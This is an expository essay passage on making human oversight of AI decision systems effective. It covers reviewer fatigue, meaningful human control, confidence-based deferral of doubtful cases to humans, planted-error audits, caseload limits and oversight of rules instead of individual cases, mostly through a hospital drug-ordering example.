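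The physician's self-control probably weakens during the day, and by the 900th order she may be reading without taking anything in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

Her intentions may be good, but if the hospital judges her by how many orders she clears, she also has a reason to approve them. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them.

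Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their view, if the physician could not have known about the allergy, she is not morally responsible for missing it, and a hospital that blames her makes her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. So if a hospital makes the review superficial to save money, it can't fairly blame the reviewer for what she misses as a result.

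People who oversee a system without a meaningful choice seem to feel less responsible for what happens. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results describe participants' feelings and don't show who could have prevented the crash. But a reviewer who feels that her approval makes no difference has less reason to read carefully.

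Sterz and colleagues argue for their conditions without testing them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science a task much like the physician's. An AI had graded students' answers to two exercises, 41 answers to each, and the experts had 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how the experts experienced the work, so they don't show which approach catches more wrong grades.

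### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider more than the person at the screen. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, because many governments wanted "meaningful human control" over them but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

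Tracking requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that always seemed to tell wolves from huskies correctly. Most of its wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it had learned to recognise the snow. It would have labelled a husky on snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal.

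A hospital can run this test on a hybrid system. An engineer can test the rules by changing the fact "no allergy" to "allergic to penicillin" and checking whether the order changes. The engineer has to test the language model by adding a sentence about the allergy to the record and checking whether the model extracts it.

Some reasons fail the test because the system can't represent them. If a patient would rather risk kidney damage than a fall, and the rules don't include this preference, the order stays the same whatever he wants. The physician could respond to his reason, but only if she learned about it in the 30 seconds she has.

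The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and accepted responsibility for it. That person need not be the last one to act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If a patient reacts to penicillin, responsibility may trace back to the manager who allowed 30 seconds per order while knowing how often the language model misses allergies. If nobody at the hospital or the software company understood this risk, the system fails the tracing condition.

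Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. After a day of approving orders, the physician knows that 30 seconds is too short. If she could have safely reported this and didn't, she again bears some of the responsibility.

The same hospital can satisfy one account and not the other. Suppose a committee of doctors chose the rules, measured how often the language model misreads records and accepted responsibility for the results. The system might then be under meaningful human control even though the physician's review is ineffective by Sterz and colleagues' standard.

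A system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. People can also disagree about whose reasons the system should track. A hospital's budget officer and its patients might give different answers, and no test of the software would show which is right.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. A hospital would not meet this standard just by showing that a trained physician had signed every order.

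They describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm. In a handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires her to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged, well enough that she and the system do better together than either does alone. The physician might manage a handover if the system reports that it can't read a record. Error detection is much harder for her because a wrong order looks like any other order.

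The number of errors she catches is a poor measure of harm, because a few severe errors can outweigh many minor ones. Severe errors are also rare, so the effect of review on them is hard to measure. Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a severe error and review stops half of these. In a trial with 20,000 reviewed orders and 20,000 unreviewed ones, about 10 severe errors would remain in the first group and 20 in the second. That difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

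Gaube and colleagues leave open how organisations should evaluate oversight in practice. They note that legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria, a difficulty that also affects Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They offer a template for recording who monitors what, who can intervene and how, and they applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but these trials did not measure whether filling the gaps reduces harm.

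### Deferring the doubtful cases to a human

The physician would have more time for each order if she saw fewer. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human oversight, in which a person accepts or rejects each of the machine's predictions, from "learning to abstain", in which a separate component assigns each case to the machine or the human. Deferral takes the second approach, so the human has final authority only over the cases she receives.

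A simple rule can determine which cases to defer. Let p be the probability that the system is right about a case, h the probability that the human would be right, c the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. If the system keeps the case, the average cost is (1 − p)L. If it defers, the average cost is c + (1 − h)L, because someone has to pay for the review and the human may also be wrong. Deferring is cheaper when

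c + (1 − h)L < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

p < h − c/L

If the human is right 90% of the time, a review costs 5, and an error costs 100, the threshold is 0.90 − 5/100 = 0.85.

| System's probability of being right | Cost of keeping the case | Cost of deferring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30 | 15 | Defer |
| 0.80 | 20 | 15 | Defer |
| 0.88 | 12 | 15 | Keep |
| 0.97 | 3 | 15 | Keep |

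At 0.88, the human is slightly more likely to be right than the system. But reviewing 100 such cases would cost 500, and she would save only 200 by preventing two errors.

The threshold rises with the cost of an error and is 0.895 when that cost is 1,000. But it never rises above h, however high the cost, so the rule never sends the human a case that the system is more likely to get right. No choice of c and L guarantees a human judgement, so anyone who agrees with Binns that a person deserves one has to reject the rule.

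The rule depends on the system's probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that when it gives 95%, it is right about 95% of the time. Suppose it gives 95% for 1,000 cases but is right in only 75% of them. Under the rule, it keeps them all, and its 250 errors cost 25,000. Deferring them to the human would have cost 15,000: 5,000 for the reviews and 10,000 for the human's 100 errors. A system can also be too cautious. If it gives 80% for cases that it gets right 97% of the time, it defers them under the rule, and errors per 1,000 rise from 30 to 100.

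A system can be well calibrated when a hospital installs it and become less so later. Punzi and colleagues list changes in the data among the things overseers need to watch for, since patients, equipment and seasons change. A new scanner, for example, might make the system wrong more often without making it less confident.

The rule also fails when the reviewer is tired. If her accuracy falls to 75% by the end of a shift, the correct threshold falls to 0.70. If the threshold stays at 0.85, a case the system has an 80% chance of getting right still goes to her, at an average cost of 30, when letting the system decide would have cost 20. There is evidence that doctors' decisions change during a working session. In a 2014 study of more than 21,000 visits for respiratory infections, Linder and colleagues found that the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a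 session than in the first. They suggested that tired clinicians take the easier option.

Deferral can also reduce a reviewer's accuracy over a longer period. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. They cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they started using it, and in 22.4% afterward. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. But if reviewers' accuracy declined similarly, a hospital that used last year's estimate of h would defer too many cases.

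The value of h should also come from the cases that reach the human. A blurred scan that confuses the software may confuse the radiologist too. If she is right on 90% of all scans but only 70% of the blurred ones, the threshold for blurred scans should be 0.65.

### Deferral systems in medicine

The best-known example of deferral in medicine is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. It learns from past cases when to use a diagnostic AI's answer and when to defer to clinicians, based on the AI's confidence score. In a test on British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual arrangement, in which two people read each scan and another settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. On tuberculosis scans, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without missing more disease, but only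 for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

These gains are large, but the tests used old cases that clinicians had assessed as part of their normal mix of work. The tests don't show how accurate the same clinicians would be if they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

A more recent system stages liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) from CT scans. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, it reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0% on the test data. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, while the model was better at recognising early fibrosis. On an index of how well it separated the stages, where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.92 on internal data and 0.87 and 0.86 on data from elsewhere. A hospital would need to test such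 a system on its own patients before letting it decide which scans a radiologist can skip.

These were also tests on collected scans, whereas the chest X-ray software ChestLink already uses a simpler form of deferral in an approved product.

Sterz and colleagues describe another variant, based on conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a human chooses among them. On some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. But this restriction takes away part of the human's final authority, and in up to 5% of cases she isn't allowed to give the right answer.

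### Designing the reviewer's job

The hospital can also decide whether the physician sees the system's answer before forming her own. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then notices mainly the details that fit it. They cite research in which making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly countered this effect but also made the system less acceptable to them.

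*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett and colleagues, found no advantage in having clinicians judge a case before seeing the model's answer. But the model did so well alone that clinicians who moved towards its answer usually improved theirs. Judging first should help most when the model is wrong, and an average over mostly correct answers is a poor test of that. An independent first judgement might still reduce the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found among radiologists.

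Judging first takes as long as doing the work without the system, so the physician can't do it for 960 orders. She could do it for a random one in 20, if she had time to read those records properly. The hospital would then also have an estimate of her unaided accuracy, which it needs for the deferral rule.

Another option is to plant known errors among the orders and record how many she catches. Airports have long tested security staff this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people who searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This suggests that people reviewing a good AI system need such tests, because its errors are rare and therefore easier to miss.

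Planting errors makes them more common, so it may improve attention as well as measure it. Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at identifying them later. If the physician catches 60 out of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. But the hospital can plant only errors that someone has thought of, and it must make sure that none reaches a patient.

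Limiting the caseload gives reviewers more time for each case and reduces fatigue. In the United States, federal rules limit a person examining cervical smears under a microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours, which allows almost five minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. Congress called for limits in 1988, after press reports that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers. A government can therefore regulate the pace of review, but the right limit for drug orders may be quite different. A hospital could look for that limit by planting errors at several caseloads and finding the point where detection starts to fall.

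A caseload limit also restricts the deferral rule. If a proper review takes five minutes, one physician can review 96 orders in eight hours without a break. A system that defers 200 orders a day therefore needs at least two more physicians or a lower threshold. If the hospital provides neither, each review gets shorter and h falls.

Finally, the physician needs to be able to reject an order without suffering for it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let an output stand if they have to report every override and doubt they could justify one. They don't test this, but it fits Albright's finding that following a recommendation can protect a judge from blame. The hospital could replace the four-minute form with a one-line reason, and ask for one on a random sample of both approvals and rejections, so that approving is no longer the physician's only way to avoid explaining herself.

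Promising not to punish people may not be enough. Many airlines tell pilots that they won't face discipline for abandoning a landing. Yet in 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation reported that pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches, although airline policies called for abandoning them. A pilot close to the runway has a schedule to keep and strongly expects to land safely. A physician with a queue of orders is under similar pressure to continue.

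Overrides should also be examined, even if people are protected from punishment for them, because most judges in Angelova and colleagues' bail study made their decisions less accurate by overriding the algorithm. A hospital could compare each physician's rejections with what later happened to the patients, and use the results to train her or to change which orders she receives.

### Authority over rules instead of cases

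Humans can also exercise authority over the rules and leave individual cases to the system. In a hybrid system with explicit rules, a committee could approve the rules before anyone uses them, auditors could check a sample of outcomes, and officials could hear appeals, but nobody would review ordinary cases.

This can satisfy the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, legislators or policymakers as well as the operator. Gaube and colleagues also count such work as oversight. They separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and change the system. They add a compliance layer, where a hospital officer might, for example, order a model to be retrained based on patients' reports.

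The main advantage of overseeing rules instead of individual decisions is scale. If an agency makes a million decisions a year, spending five minutes on each would take about 83,000 hours, or the work of 50 full-time staff. The table uses invented numbers to show one way of overseeing the rules.

| Task | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the rules | 500 rules, five people, two hours each | 5,000 |
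| Audit outcomes | 2,000 random cases, 30 minutes each | 1,000 |
| Hear appeals | 5,000 appeals, one hour each | 5,000 |
| Total | | 11,000 |

Seven people could do this work. Each rule would get ten hours of attention, far more than anyone could give each case. The agency would also treat people with the same recorded facts alike, and anyone who objected to a rule could challenge it for everybody.

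An audit of random cases can miss a rare error, though, just as testing can. A sample of 2,000 has about a 14% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. Punzi and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can also hide errors that affect only part of the data. If a system is right for only 50% of a group that makes up 5% of applicants, but for 96% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still almost 94%. Auditors therefore need to sample each important group and each rule separately.

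Approving the rules of a hybrid system doesn't verify the output of its neural part, so auditors have to compare the facts it extracts with the original records. This takes much longer than checking that the rules ran correctly.

Appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong and can object. If 1,000 people receive a wrong decision and 5% of them appeal, 950 errors remain. The officials who hear appeals also see a biased sample of the system's mistakes, because hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high.

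With this arrangement, humans have final authority over the rules but not over each recommendation, unless an appeal can suspend a decision before it takes effect. This harms people whose circumstances the committee didn't foresee. The man who misses his third appointment because his father is dying would lose his benefits without anyone considering his reason. His appeal might restore them, and might lead the committee to add an exception for the next person.

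A caseworker who reviewed his case first could have prevented the suspension, but only if she had time to ask why he was absent. With only 30 seconds, she would have seen three missed appointments and no illness on record, and probably approved the suspension.
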